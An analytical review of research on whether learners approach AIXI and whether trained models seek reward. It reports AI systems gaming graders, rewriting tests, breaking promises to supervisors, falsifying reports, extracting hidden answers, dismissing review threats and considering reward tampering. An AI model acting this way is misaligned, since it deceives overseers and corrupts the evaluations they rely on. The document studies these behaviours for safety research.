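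So a limited learner can, in one clear sense, approach AIXI or something very close to it, if it is designed to do so and given ever more time. Nobody can say how much time is enough. Every computable learner can also be improved on. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) points out that for every computable predictor, there is another of about the same speed that does infinitely better on some sequence, by confidently predicting the opposite of what the first predicts. One can add this rival to a mixture of predictors, but the mixture then has a rival of its own.

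### The price of brute force

Hutter's AIXItl avoids uncomputability by using only programs of at most l bits, each run for at most t steps per cycle. Each program reads the history and outputs an action and an estimate of its expected reward, and AIXItl takes the action with the highest estimate. Because a program could get its action chosen by overestimating, AIXItl admits only programs for which it has found a proof, of limited length, that the estimate never exceeds the program's true expected reward. Hutter showed that AIXItl does at least as well, by AIXI's own standard, as any agent that stays within the same limits and has such a proof.

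AIXItl, a computable version of AIXI, takes about t × 2ˡ steps to choose each action, where l is the maximum program length in bits and t is the number of steps each program may run. If l is 100, the length of about a dozen characters of text, there are about 10³⁰ programs. If each program gets a million steps, a computer that performs 10¹⁸ steps a second needs about 40 billion years to choose one action.

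More computing power barely brings AIXItl closer to AIXI. Genewein and colleagues conservatively estimate that effective computing power, which combines better hardware, more spending and better algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. Each extra bit of program length doubles AIXItl's work, so a tenfold increase allows 3.3 more bits. Ten years of such growth would lengthen its programs by only 33 bits, or about four characters, so if capable machines are approaching AIXI, they are not doing it by running AIXItl with more computing power.

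### Pac-Man with a short memory

*A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (2011), by Joel Veness, Hutter and three colleagues, describes the best-known attempt to build a practical version of AIXI. Their program, MC-AIXI-CTW, replaces the two parts of AIXI that are impossible to run.

The program predicts using context tree weighting, a method from data compression. Its hypotheses are rules in which the next bit depends only on a limited number of recent bits, and simpler rules get more weight. There are 458,330 ways to structure such a rule with a memory of up to five bits, but the method averages over all of them exactly while updating only six nodes of a tree for each new bit. The program plans by sampling possible futures from its predictions, and it spends most of its samples on the actions that look best so far.

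This was the scaled-down AIXI whose success at small games had raised Hutter's hopes. In the hardest game, a version of Pac-Man, it could not see the whole maze and received 16 bits per step about nearby walls, food within smelling distance, and whether a ghost was in view. It learned to avoid walls, find food and run from ghosts, but not to chase the ghosts after eating a power pill, when they become worth catching.

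The experiment showed that AIXI's two halves, a weighted average of hypotheses and a search through futures, work together in practice when the hypotheses are simple enough. It is weaker evidence about whether learners come closer to AIXI as they improve. *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, 2023) lists MC-AIXI-CTW as both practical and Bayes-optimal, which it is for its own small set of hypotheses. The paper lists MuZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaZero, as practical but not Bayes-optimal. MuZero plays chess and Go at a superhuman level, so the stronger program kept less of AIXI's design.

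### Doing without the search

Perhaps learners can reach AIXI's level of reward without working as AIXI does. Catt and colleagues designed Self-AIXI to test this in theory. It keeps AIXI's average over environments but replaces the search through future actions with a prediction of its own behaviour. For each action now available, it estimates the reward that would follow if it took that action and then carried on as it expects itself to:

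$$a_t := \arg\max_{a} Q^{\zeta}_{\xi}(h, a)$$

Here h is the history, ξ is the average over environments, ζ is the agent's average over policies it might be following, and Q is the expected reward.

Suppose the agent repeatedly runs a small maze that it already knows. At the first junction, Right earns 0.4 and ends the run. Left leads to a second junction, where Left earns 1 and Right earns nothing. AIXI works out that it would go Left twice, so it values Left at the first junction at 1. Self-AIXI plans only one step ahead and uses a model of itself to predict what it will do after that. If the model gives a probability of 0.5 to going Left at the second junction, then Left at the first is worth 0.5. That is more than the 0.4 for Right, so the agent goes Left. At the second junction it goes Left again, because that earns 1, and its model then gives that choice a higher probability on the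 next run. After enough runs, its estimates match AIXI's.

If the model starts at 0.3, however, the agent goes Right. It never reaches the second junction and never finds out that it would have gone Left there.

Catt and colleagues prove that Self-AIXI's expected reward converges to AIXI's, provided that the agent's shortfall after actions it avoids is not much larger than its shortfall after actions it takes. They conjecture that this condition holds outside exotic cases. In small experiments, an approximation of Self-AIXI beat a comparable approximation of AIXI in three of five environments and matched it in the other two.

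In *A Model-Free Universal AI*, Kim and Lee (2026) consider the assumption unjustified and replace it with a little random exploration. An agent that occasionally goes Left at random will see what it does at the second junction and correct its model of itself. They prove that Self-AIXI then falls short of the best possible reward by at most a margin that depends on how often it explores.

Kim and Lee's own agent, AIQI, also drops the model of the environment. It predicts only returns, where a return is the total reward over the next H steps, with later rewards counting for less. It uses the history so far to predict the return for each available action, then picks the action with the highest prediction. Because the true return becomes known only H steps later, they insert past returns into the history at intervals of N steps and run N predictors side by side, each covering its own set of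 steps.

AIQI eventually comes within any chosen margin of the best possible reward in every environment of a given class. For a margin of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, with each reward counting for 90 per cent of the one before, the theorem requires a random action about once in 1,000 steps, returns recorded in 1,000 levels, a horizon of 66 steps, and intervals of 104 steps.

AIXI does not meet this standard, because it can stop exploring too soon. In the earlier example, going Up always gave 1/2 and a long run of Down might lead to a steady 1. Suppose the first 1 comes on the fourth Down in a row. An AIQI that had settled on Up would find it by choosing Down at random four times in a row. The theorem guarantees that this will eventually happen, but with these settings it happens only about once in 16 trillion steps, which is too rare to be useful.

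The two agents also differ when they learn from somebody else's experience. Suppose AIQI studies the records of a driver who always crashes on motorways. It will predict a low return for taking the motorway, even if it could drive there safely, because it bases its prediction on what followed that choice in the records. AIXI would use the same records to learn how roads and cars work, and then plan its own driving. Kim and Lee prove that AIQI can fail in this way in environments where AIXI succeeds.

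No one can run either agent in full. AIQI's predictors must include a correct account of AIQI's own future returns, which depend on those predictors. Kim and Lee meet this condition with reflective oracles, imaginary devices that can answer questions about programs that consult them. Still, the results suggest that a learner may converge on AIXI's performance without its search or even a model of the world, provided that it has an extremely good predictor of some kind. The case for real systems therefore depends mostly on whether training produces such predictors.

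### Why pretraining might lead to universal prediction

Language models first learn to predict the next piece of text. An argument from meta-learning (learning how to learn) connects this training with Solomonoff's predictor.

Suppose a network is trained on records of coin tosses, half from fair coins and half from double-headed ones, and has to state the probability that the next toss is a head. Among records that begin with a head, five in six have another head next. A network that minimises its prediction error must therefore answer 5/6 after one head, which is the answer Bayes' rule gives, although nobody has programmed the rule into it. In general, if training sequences come from many sources in fixed proportions, the best predictor is the Bayesian average over those sources, with the proportions as prior probabilities. If the sources included every computable one, weighted by simplicity,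 the best predictor would be Solomonoff's.

In *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024), Jordi Grau-Moya, Tim Genewein and colleagues ran random programs on a universal machine, with limits on length and running time, and trained networks to predict the output. Training on this data also improved the networks' performance on some other kinds of sequences, which suggests that they had learned generally useful patterns. One could then raise the limits gradually and enlarge the networks to match.

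People, not random programs, write the text on the internet, but its sources are also enormously varied. Genewein and colleagues think pretraining on it approximates universal prediction, within resource limits and more closely with scale. Building an agent along AIXI's lines would mean adding explicit planning. They leave open how far present systems do this, and they describe their argument as support for a conjecture, "neither complete nor conclusive".

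Ebtekar and colleagues argue that only universal prediction could explain why general-purpose models work. They give the example of an unknown rule that assigns each whole number from 0 to 18 a number in the same range. The rule turns 4 into 4, 8 into 8 and 11 into 11, and the task is to predict what it does to 0. About 288 quintillion rules fit these examples, and they divide equally among the nineteen possible answers. Most people would say 0, but preferring "leave the number unchanged" needs a justification, because a cubic formula fits just as well and gives 9. Experience with earlier puzzles does not provide one, because working out how they relate to the next puzzle is a puzzle of the same kind. Evolution faces the same difficulty, since selection can only work with the variety that the first population happens to contain.

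Their answer is to favour rules that are accessible, meaning that a short program can produce them with the help of everything the learner already has, such as its software, its stored data and the web. They call this stock of information q and prove that

$$L(M^q,x)-L(\mu_p,x)\ \le\ \mathrm{MI}^q(p:x)+c$$

L is the total prediction loss in bits on the data x, M^q is Solomonoff's predictor with access to q, and μₚ is any rival predictor with code p. MI is the information about x that the rival's code adds to q, and c is a constant. A rival whose code contains 500 bits about next season's football results can beat M^q by at most about 500 bits when predicting them. Without such advance knowledge, no rival can do much better than M^q.

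The theorem concerns a predictor that nobody can run. Ebtekar and colleagues offer what they call preliminary evidence linking it to real systems. For instance, other researchers have proved that a wide network with randomly chosen parameters is disproportionately likely to compute a function that a much narrower network could compute. Narrow networks resemble short programs, but researchers don't yet know whether this preference extends to all short programs or whether practical training preserves it. Ebtekar and colleagues also warn against attributing the preference for simplicity entirely to training data. Even after training on program output, a network could give any output on inputs it has not seen, so some of the preference must come from the network or the training method.

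Ebtekar works at AIXI Labs, and Hutter, who proposed AIXI, co-wrote *Learning Universal Predictors*. Much of the evidence for convergence comes from people who already favour the theory, which is a reason to check carefully how much their theorems cover.

### What an approximate predictor loses

Real training never finds the best possible predictor. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, work out how much this matters. Let η be the extra loss, in bits over a whole sequence, that a trained predictor suffers compared with the ideal average. For an environment with prior weight w, they prove that the trained predictor's total squared error is at most

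$$1.1\left(\log_2\frac{1}{w}+\frac{\eta}{w}\right)$$

The ideal predictor needs only the logarithm of 1/w, where w is the environment's weight. If w is 2⁻³⁰, about one in a billion, the base-2 logarithm is 30, while η/w is more than 10 million even if η is only 0.01 bits.

Li and Teng also show how to build a predictor that fails this badly, so the problem isn't just a weakness of the proof. They take an opening that only one training sequence in 2³⁰ begins with, and replace the 10 million predictions after it with coin tosses. Each replacement adds at most one bit of loss when the opening occurs, but the opening is so rare that the average loss rises by no more than 0.01 bits. Checking the predictor's average score wouldn't reveal the failure. Averaged over environments in the proportions used for training, the extra squared error is at most about 0.7 × η, or 0.007.

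A predictor can therefore look more and more universal on average while remaining useless in particular environments. Giving a neglected family of tasks a share λ of the training data replaces w with λ in the bound. With a share of 1 per cent and the same η, the extra error drops from the order of 10 million to the order of 8. This supports the common practice of adding data for important but rare tasks. It also means that the people who choose the data decide where the predictor becomes reliable. A model trained on human text approaches an average over the sources of human text, in which many very simple programs have almost no weight because nobody writes the output those programs print.

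The result is new, and Li and Teng disclose that they used AI tools to develop and draft all the proofs, which they then checked and revised. The finite-data part of their analysis does not cover test sequences longer than those in training, although AIXI's theory is about long lives. A tiny error rate also does not keep η small, because a model that loses a thousandth of a bit per word compared with the ideal has lost 100 bits after 100,000 words.

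*Prediction Under Imperfect Compression* (2026), by Li, Teng and two colleagues, reports a similar result for learners that pick one short description of the data instead of averaging over many. Their total prediction error is guaranteed to stay finite if the chosen description is always within a fixed number of bits of the best one, but not if it is only within a fixed percentage. For a million-bit description, a margin of one per cent is 10,000 bits, which is enough to allow a badly wrong hypothesis.

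Some of the gap between limited learners and AIXI may never close, however good training becomes. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) explains how to predict sequences efficiently, given an estimate of the length of the shortest program that prints a given string within a time limit. Modern encryption is a reason to doubt that anyone can make such estimates in general. A cipher turns a short secret key into a long stream of bits that looks random. The cipher's code and a 256-bit key together form a fairly short program that prints the stream, so Solomonoff's predictor would make a limited number of mistakes and then predict the rest perfectly. A practical learner that predicted the stream better than chance would have broken the cipher. A defender of convergence can fairly reply that few environments that matter resemble a cipher, but would then have to specify which environments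 the claim covers.

### Learners smaller than their world

Pei Wang would reject the idea that AIXI is what learners approach as they improve. He defines intelligence as adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources. A system in this position has fixed processing capacity and faces tasks that can arrive at any moment, have deadlines, and may concern anything. Wang's reasoning program, NARS, divides its processing time among tasks by priority and forgets what it seldom uses, neither of which AIXI has to do. By Wang's standard, a system with more memory can take on more, but it gets no closer to a state where it doesn't have to leave anything out.

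The difference is clearest when time is limited. AIXI's environment waits for each action, however long the calculation takes. But when a shelf starts to fall on a robot, a program that finds a decent move in half a second is better than one that finds the perfect move in ten. Legg and Hutter could answer that their measure can give the quick program a higher score, if it is applied to the whole robot in a world that does not wait. That defends AIXI as a standard for judging results, but it also implies that the best program for a given computer may look nothing like a cut-down AIXI. Limited learners may therefore improve without becoming more like AIXI.

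The "big world" argument is that an agent is always smaller than its world. Suppose two rules for predicting the weather take turns, each holding for 1,000 days, and an agent can store only one. If it learns one rule and stops, it is right half the time. If it relearns after every change, guessing at random for the 100 days this takes, it is right 95 per cent of the time. A larger agent could store both rules and would only have to recognise which one applies. But in a world with a million rules, the larger agent could not store them all either, so it too would do better to keep relearning.

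Lewandowski and colleagues give this a mathematical form by treating the agent as a finite pattern inside a world that can run any program, like a cluster of cells in the Game of Life. Such an agent is always smaller than its world, no matter how much it grows. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer could in principle make the agent larger than its environment, and in AIXI's theory both are unlimited. They also show that an agent pursuing their own goal, interactivity, does worse if it stops learning, but that goal rewards continued learning and so partly builds in the conclusion. By contrast, a heating system that only has to keep a room at 20 degrees might use one fixed rule forever, in a world of any size.

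AIXI also adapts continually, revising its probabilities at every step because its knowledge is incomplete. A limited learner has the further problem of limited capacity, so it must relearn what it has dropped. Kim and Lee acknowledge that universal theories avoid this problem by assuming a perfect learner, and Genewein and colleagues list continual learning among the practical weaknesses of today's models, along with very long tasks and robust planning. The big-world argument is therefore a strong objection to the idea that learners settle into one final, AIXI-like policy. It is a weaker objection to the more modest claim that, on a fixed range of tasks, the gap between their predictions and the ideal shrinks as they grow.

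### Better prediction does not bring the same goal

Even the modest claim covers only half of AIXI, because the evidence about pretraining, compression and simplicity concerns the sum over programs and not the square bracket that contains the goal. Wyeth and Hutter's extension of AIXI to other utility functions shows that a system could predict as well as AIXI while pursuing something other than reward. Self-AIXI, defined by Catt and colleagues, and AIQI, defined by Kim and Lee, pursue reward only because their definitions include a step that picks the action with the highest expected reward. The theorems about these agents establish how well they succeed, but not that a learner without that step would acquire it.

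Better prediction can even make agents behave less alike. Take two warehouse robots with ten steps left, one that maximises reward and one that maximises the number of parcels it believes are on the belt. The first should try to program the delusion box only if the chance of success is above one in six. At first both robots put that chance at 10 per cent, so both pack parcels and an observer cannot tell them apart. They then learn more about the box and correctly raise the figure to 90 per cent. Their predictions still agree and are now closer to AIXI's, but the reward maximiser tries to program the box while the other robot keeps packing.

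A learner that approached the top Legg-Hutter score would have to program the box too, because the score includes environments where tampering earns more reward. High scores on predicting text, or on tasks where reward and the intended result go together, are not evidence that a learner is approaching that score.

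## Do trained systems act to obtain reward?

The robot that maximised reward and the robot that maximised parcels behaved identically until both learned that the delusion box would probably work. It is similarly difficult to tell what a real system is pursuing, because behaviour that scores well in training is usually consistent with several goals the system might have learned. Maximising reward, as AIXI does, is only one of them.

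### Habit, proxy, score and reward

Suppose a trainer wants a robot to pack parcels. A camera counts closed boxes, full or empty, and a wire carries the count to the robot as its reward. After training, the robot closes one empty box after another. It may have learned a habit, an arm movement that happened to close boxes. It may pursue a proxy for packing, such as closed boxes. It may pursue a high count from the camera. Or it may pursue a high number on the wire, as AIXI would.

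The table shows how each robot would respond to three changes, assuming that it knows about the camera's new rule and about the switch.

| What the robot learned | The boxes stand 10 cm further away | The camera starts ignoring empty boxes | A switch raises the number on the wire but not the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habit | Misses the boxes | Repeats the same movement | Ignores the switch |
| Proxy | Closes boxes | Keeps closing empty boxes | Ignores the switch |
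| Score | Closes boxes | Starts filling boxes | Ignores the switch |
| Reward | Closes boxes | Starts filling boxes | Uses the switch |

A robot whose goal was to pack parcels would have filled the boxes from the start. Score and reward are the hardest goals to tell apart in practice, because they rise and fall together in most experiments.

AIXI pursues reward by definition. Turner's view, that reward shapes a policy without becoming its goal, is compatible with all four robots but gives no particular reason to expect the reward maximiser. An experiment can therefore distinguish the two views only if a reward maximiser would behave differently in it from the other three robots.

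### The coin at the end of the level

The early evidence concerns proxies and comes from CoinRun, a simple video game. The player starts at the left of a level and has to dodge enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which gives a reward of 10. Nothing else gives a reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained networks on many different computer-generated levels, but always put the coin at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When tested on levels with the coin somewhere else, the networks still ran and jumped competently, but they generally ignored the coin and went to the end.

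The researchers call this goal misgeneralisation: in a new situation, the agent keeps its abilities but acts as though it were pursuing a different reward from the one used in training. To rule out mere habit, their definition compares how probable the agent's behaviour would be if it were pursuing some goal with how probable it would be if the agent were a device following a fixed rule. Suppose a robot reaches an exit by taking ten correct turns at two-way junctions. A rule picked at random would do this with a probability of 1/1024, or about 0.001. A robot that wants to reach the exit and turns correctly 90 per cent of the time would do it with a probability of 0.35. Dividing by 100, to allow for a hundred places the robot might have wanted to reach, gives 0.0035. This is still higher than 0.001, so a goal is the better explanation.

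The share of coins an agent collects can be a misleading measure of whether it seeks the coin, because an agent that ignores the coin will often run into it by accident. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 levels got the coin in 59.13 per cent of the test levels, compared with 55.50 per cent for a baseline agent. The small difference may only reflect the first agent's greater skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

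More varied training helps a lot. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels, their agents went for the coin far more reliably. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of a level could also find coins elsewhere. Variation helped less in mazes, where a network that had always found cheese in the upper right corner kept heading there. The reliance on location persisted even when training spread the cheese over a small region around that corner.

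Langosco and colleagues also trained a network to reach a yellow line. When it then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem, it went for the gem 89 per cent of the time. In another game, a network needed keys to open chests but got a reward only for opening the chests. Keys were scarce during training. When they became plentiful, the network routinely collected all of them before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were useless.

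In its first altered level, AIXI would also be unsure whether the coin or the wall had been bringing the reward, since both hypotheses fit its history. But it would probably pick up a coin near its path, just in case, and it would go back if it found no reward at the wall. *CoinRun* describes a case where a modified agent returns for the coin and the standard agent stays stuck. This is strong evidence that AIXI does not predict what these networks do, and it fits Turner's view well.

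However, the networks in the original experiment were unlikely to behave like AIXI, because they chose their moves from the picture on the screen, had no memory, and never received the reward as an input. The experiment shows that training on reward can produce a capable agent with a goal other than reward, but it provides little evidence about a system that understands how its developers train it.

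### A model that marks its own work

Language models can understand a rule about reward, so researchers can test whether they exploit it. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) tests a simple case. ("Wireheading" means taking control of one's own reward signal.) The model writes an answer and grades it from 0 to 1, and that grade is its reward. A model that grades its imperfect answers honestly might get 0.6, but it could get the maximum by always writing 1, even for nonsense. In the paper's experiments, models inflated their grades.

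AIXI would give itself a 1 as soon as it had worked out the rule. The two-score policy from the earlier example would also learn to write 1, though more slowly. Suppose its two actions are writing 0.6 and writing 1, each with a probability of one half. With a step size of 1, writing 1 raises the score for writing 1 by 0.5, and writing 0.6 lowers that same score by 0.3. The score rises by an average of 0.1 per attempt, so the policy drifts towards writing 1 without representing reward.

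Grade inflation therefore does not show which of the two views is correct. A follow-up experiment could tell the trained model that its reward will be 1 minus the grade it writes. A reward maximiser that believed this would immediately write 0, while a model with only a habit of writing 1 would continue to do so.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) reports a more careful experiment of this kind by researchers at OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader, the automated process that scores its answers, and lets its beliefs about what the grader rewards guide its behaviour. This definition covers both the pursuit of a score and the pursuit of reward.

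To change a model's beliefs, the researchers trained it a little further on thousands of invented documents, such as memos, news articles and style guides. Some claimed that OpenAI's code grader prefers list comprehensions, a compact way of building a list in Python, to ordinary loops. The documents described only what the grader and others prefer, never how AI models behave, because a model might simply have copied any behaviour they described.

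Installing one belief is not enough. A model that starts writing comprehensions may be trying to please the grader, but it may also have concluded that users probably like them too. The researchers therefore set the grader against another party. One copy of the model learns that the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer loops, and a second copy learns the reverse. The measure is the difference between the two copies:

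$$R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

R is the rate at which a copy uses feature f, here comprehensions. G is the grader, D is the other party, and the subscripts give their preferences. If the first copy uses comprehensions in 80 per cent of its programs and the second in 30 per cent, the gap is 50 points in the grader's favour. A model whose choices did not depend on either party's preferences would have a gap of zero, and one that followed users' preferences over the grader's would have a negative gap. The researchers convert the rates to log-odds for many comparisons, because a rate already close to 100 per cent cannot rise much.

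They checked the method on models they deliberately trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. It identified the right party in most cases, but the model trained to please users slightly favoured the grader in three of the four sets of tests.

They then applied it to o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, at four points in a capability-focused training run that included no safety training. Averaged over fourteen coding tests, the model sided more with the grader as training went on, whether the grader's opponent was the users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented European law. The increase was clear on some tests and small or uncertain on others. When the documents set two of those opponents against each other, the gap between them changed much less.

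Another test involved honesty. The model needed a particular editing tool to finish a coding task, but it could get the necessary rights only by promising a supervisor never to use that tool. One copy of the model had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other had learned the reverse. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise.

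| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version had broken its promise about as often before it read any documents, so it may already have assumed that graders care about finished tasks. Learning that the grader rewards honesty, however, greatly changed how often it broke its promise. A similar pattern appeared in a test where the model could falsify regulatory reports.

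An agent like AIXI would show a large gap, because its choices depend on the rewards it expects. A system acting from habit or on a fixed proxy would show a gap near zero, because its beliefs about the grader don't affect its choices. So neither habit nor a fixed proxy explains the late version's behavior well. This is evidence against the expectation that trained systems mostly won't represent reward, but it is compatible with Turner's account of how training works. AIXI has its goal from the start, whereas o3 became sensitive to its grader during training, so reward seems to have shaped that sensitivity too.

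The experiment can't show whether o3 pursued the score or the reward, because a good mark from the grader and a high reward are the same thing in the documents. It also can't show whether the model seeks good marks as an end or as a means, since a model might seek them to keep its developers from changing some other goal it has. AIXI seeks reward for its own sake, while Højmark and colleagues deliberately use a definition that includes seeking it as an end or as a means.

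### Models trained to cheat

Redwood Research, another safety organisation, supplied two models that had learned during training to cheat at programming by rewriting the tests that checked their work. Højmark and colleagues gave these models, and the originals they came from, the same documents about coding style.

The average gap in the grader's favour was 33 points for the original gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, and 86 for the version that had learned to cheat. For Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, it rose only from 2 points to 15. These figures are for the choice between comprehensions and loops in short Python tasks.

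The documents never mentioned rewriting tests, and knowing how to rewrite a test gives a model no reason to follow its grader's preference for comprehensions. Training therefore seems to have strengthened a more general tendency to satisfy graders. Someone who expects learners to converge on AIXI could take the gpt-oss-120b result as an early sign of this. Kimi K2.5 also learned to cheat, but its gap stayed small, so learning to exploit a reward doesn't reliably make a model follow its grader's preferences.

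Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's November 2025 study of reward hacking in production training as evidence that rewarding a model for behaviour its developers did not intend can lead to wider misalignment. AIXI would cheat at programming if cheating earned more reward, but it would still behave well wherever good behaviour earned more. Misbehaviour that spreads beyond what earns reward would fit Turner's view better, because on that view a reward can also strengthen tendencies that appear in other situations.

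### Announcing the reward in the prompt

It is much easier to tell a model directly what its grader rewards. In *A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward*, the instruction asks for an even number, but a hint indicates that an odd number will earn the reward. The late version of o3 followed the hint more often than either the early version or the o3 that OpenAI released, which had also received safety training.

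The late version followed the hint even when this required decoding it from Brainfuck, a programming language known for being hard to read. It sometimes still did so when the prompt said that exploiting the hint would be misaligned, or that people would review its reasoning if it did. In some transcripts, its reasoning included the conclusion that the threat of review was a bluff.

AIXI might also follow the hint, because it would treat the instruction only as evidence about what earns reward, and a hint about the reward is better evidence. The threat of review would matter to it only if the review could reduce its later reward. But the model's behavior could also have been a mistaken attempt to do what the developers wanted. In its reasoning, it often persuaded itself that they wanted to see whether it was cunning enough.

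Højmark and colleagues also stated the conflict in the prompt, which let them detect reward-seeking but not rank models. When they stated in the user's message that the grader disagreed with OpenAI's leadership, the early and late versions of o3 had almost the same gap, 50 and 48 points. When they stated the conflict elsewhere in the prompt, the early version had the larger gap. A later OpenAI model, gpt-5.5, favoured the grader by 19 and 40 points in two comparisons, but adding a label that called the task a "subtle bug" reversed the gaps to −9 and −5.

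They think the main reason is that models suspect a test. A model trying to get a high mark may decide that the grader's stated preference is a trap and that the real evaluator wants it to side with the users. It will then behave the same way as a model that cares about the users. A belief from earlier training leaves no clue in the prompt that the model is being tested, although more capable models may eventually learn to notice implanted beliefs too.

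### Thinking about reward without pursuing it

A model's reasoning can also provide evidence. Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya, writing on OpenAI's alignment blog in March 2026, studied what they call metagaming, or reasoning about feedback or oversight outside the story of the task. For instance, a model asked to file a company report might consider how the test's designers will score it. In o3, metagaming increased during capability training, on tests of both ability and alignment. On at least one test, it increased even though the model's reasoning did not get longer overall.

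The increase in reasoning did not lead to a matching increase in misbehaviour. Successful reward hacking remained very rare across the training tasks over the same period. In a test where the model could lie to a safety board about its earlier survey answers, it considered more and more ideas about what the test might reward but misbehaved about as often at the end as at the start. The researchers also ran some of the evaluations from Anthropic's study on the late version of o3 and found no misaligned behaviour. *Models may behave differently in graded episodes* questions the basic finding and rereads the published transcripts to check whether they contain metagaming.

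A model may think about its grader without trying to please it. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), which examines the effects of rewarding misbehaviour during training, includes a test in which a user claims to be one of the model's graders. Another model reads the reasoning and records separately whether it mentions the claim, whether it gives the grader as a reason to answer, and whether it suspects a test. Only giving the grader as a reason suggests anything like a wish for a good score, and even then the reasoning may not have determined the answer.

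Evidence from inside a network avoids part of this problem. According to Højmark and colleagues, Anthropic found that its model Claude Fable 5 internally distinguishes tasks that are easier to cheat at from tasks that are harder to cheat at. When researchers weakened the model's internal representation of a grader, the model behaved differently and earned less reward in training. This shows that the representation affected the model's behaviour, but not that reward was its goal. Similarly, understanding what a client will accept helps a translator produce better translations, whether she cares more about the client's approval or about the text.

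### When cheating counts as success

How evaluators treat cheating can greatly change the result of an ability test. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. METR defines cheating as improving a result by exploiting bugs in the test or using methods the task forbids. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol put exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about a hidden set of tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

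| How METR counts attempts to cheat | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement of the model's capabilities. It detected more cheating in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software, but notes that the wording of the instructions can also affect how often a model cheats.

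Legg and Hutter's measure would leave no choice about how to score cheating, because it counts a stolen answer as a success if the environment rewards it. METR's standard method instead scores what the task was meant to measure, which requires judgement because the reward alone doesn't show it.

AIXI would cheat whenever it expected more reward from cheating. A model that training had often rewarded for passing tests might cheat for the sake of the score or out of habit, so the behaviour alone doesn't show which view is right. The fact that METR was testing the model, not training it, slightly favours the pursuit of a score. A high score would not have led to any update, so a model that wanted the reward used in training, and knew that this was only a test, would have gained nothing by cheating. But it may not have known. Schoen and Nitishinskaya observe that models sometimes use "training"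 and "evaluation" almost interchangeably in their reasoning.

In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) judged that the OpenAI agents that attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026 seemed to act mainly because they wanted to understand how the test scored them, not because they wanted to steal answers. That motive would fit either an agent that pursues its score or one that pursues reward.

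### The reply from short episodes

None of these experiments gave a model a way to raise its reward without also raising its score. Defenders of AIXI can say that ordinary training rarely provides one either. Developers train current systems mostly in short episodes and make the reward signal relatively hard to reach. A system that has never tampered with the signal may simply have had no opportunity, or too little time to benefit.

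The delusion box supports this reply, because the reward-maximising robot kept packing when too few steps remained to gain from tampering. An agent with exactly AIXI's goal would therefore leave its reward signal alone in a short enough episode. Suppose it would leave the signal alone in 99 per cent of short, guarded episodes, and an agent with no interest in reward would leave it alone in all of them. Seeing no tampering in one episode then favours the second kind of agent over the first by only 100 to 99. A thousand such episodes add little evidence if the same lock prevented tampering in all of them.

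The available evidence has the same limitation. Højmark and colleagues acknowledge that they mostly used short, fairly simple programming tasks, and that their evidence of an increase during training comes from a single run of one model. In the discussion of *A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward*, one commenter argued that the model exploited the hint so openly that it seemed to want reward only in the current episode, since a model with longer plans would hide its aims. Another commenter replied that capability training had given the model little reason to hide anything, so nobody could tell which kind it was, but doubted that it was coherently pursuing a long-term goal because it could not yet do long tasks.

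But the reply also weakens the positive case for AIXI. If we can learn little from short episodes about long-horizon learners, then o3's growing sensitivity to its grader is weak evidence that such learners will pursue reward. Graders are also less well protected than the reward signal. In tests designed to bring out reward-seeking, the o3 versions that could run commands searched for grading scripts, marking guides or answer keys in roughly a quarter to a third of samples. Models that interfere with graders but not the reward signal may care only about scores, or they may have been able to reach only the graders.

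One could test this by training copies of a model on episodes of different lengths, then telling each copy about a safe switch that raises its reward but not its score. Suppose honest work earns 0.6 a step, and reaching the switch takes five steps without reward, after which every step earns 1. Work then earns more in a ten-step episode (6 against 5), but the switch earns more in a twenty-step episode (15 against 12). A reward maximiser that understood this would use the switch only in episodes of at least 13 steps. A model that pursued its score would ignore the switch at any length. A model acting only from habit would use it only if training had rewarded something similar.
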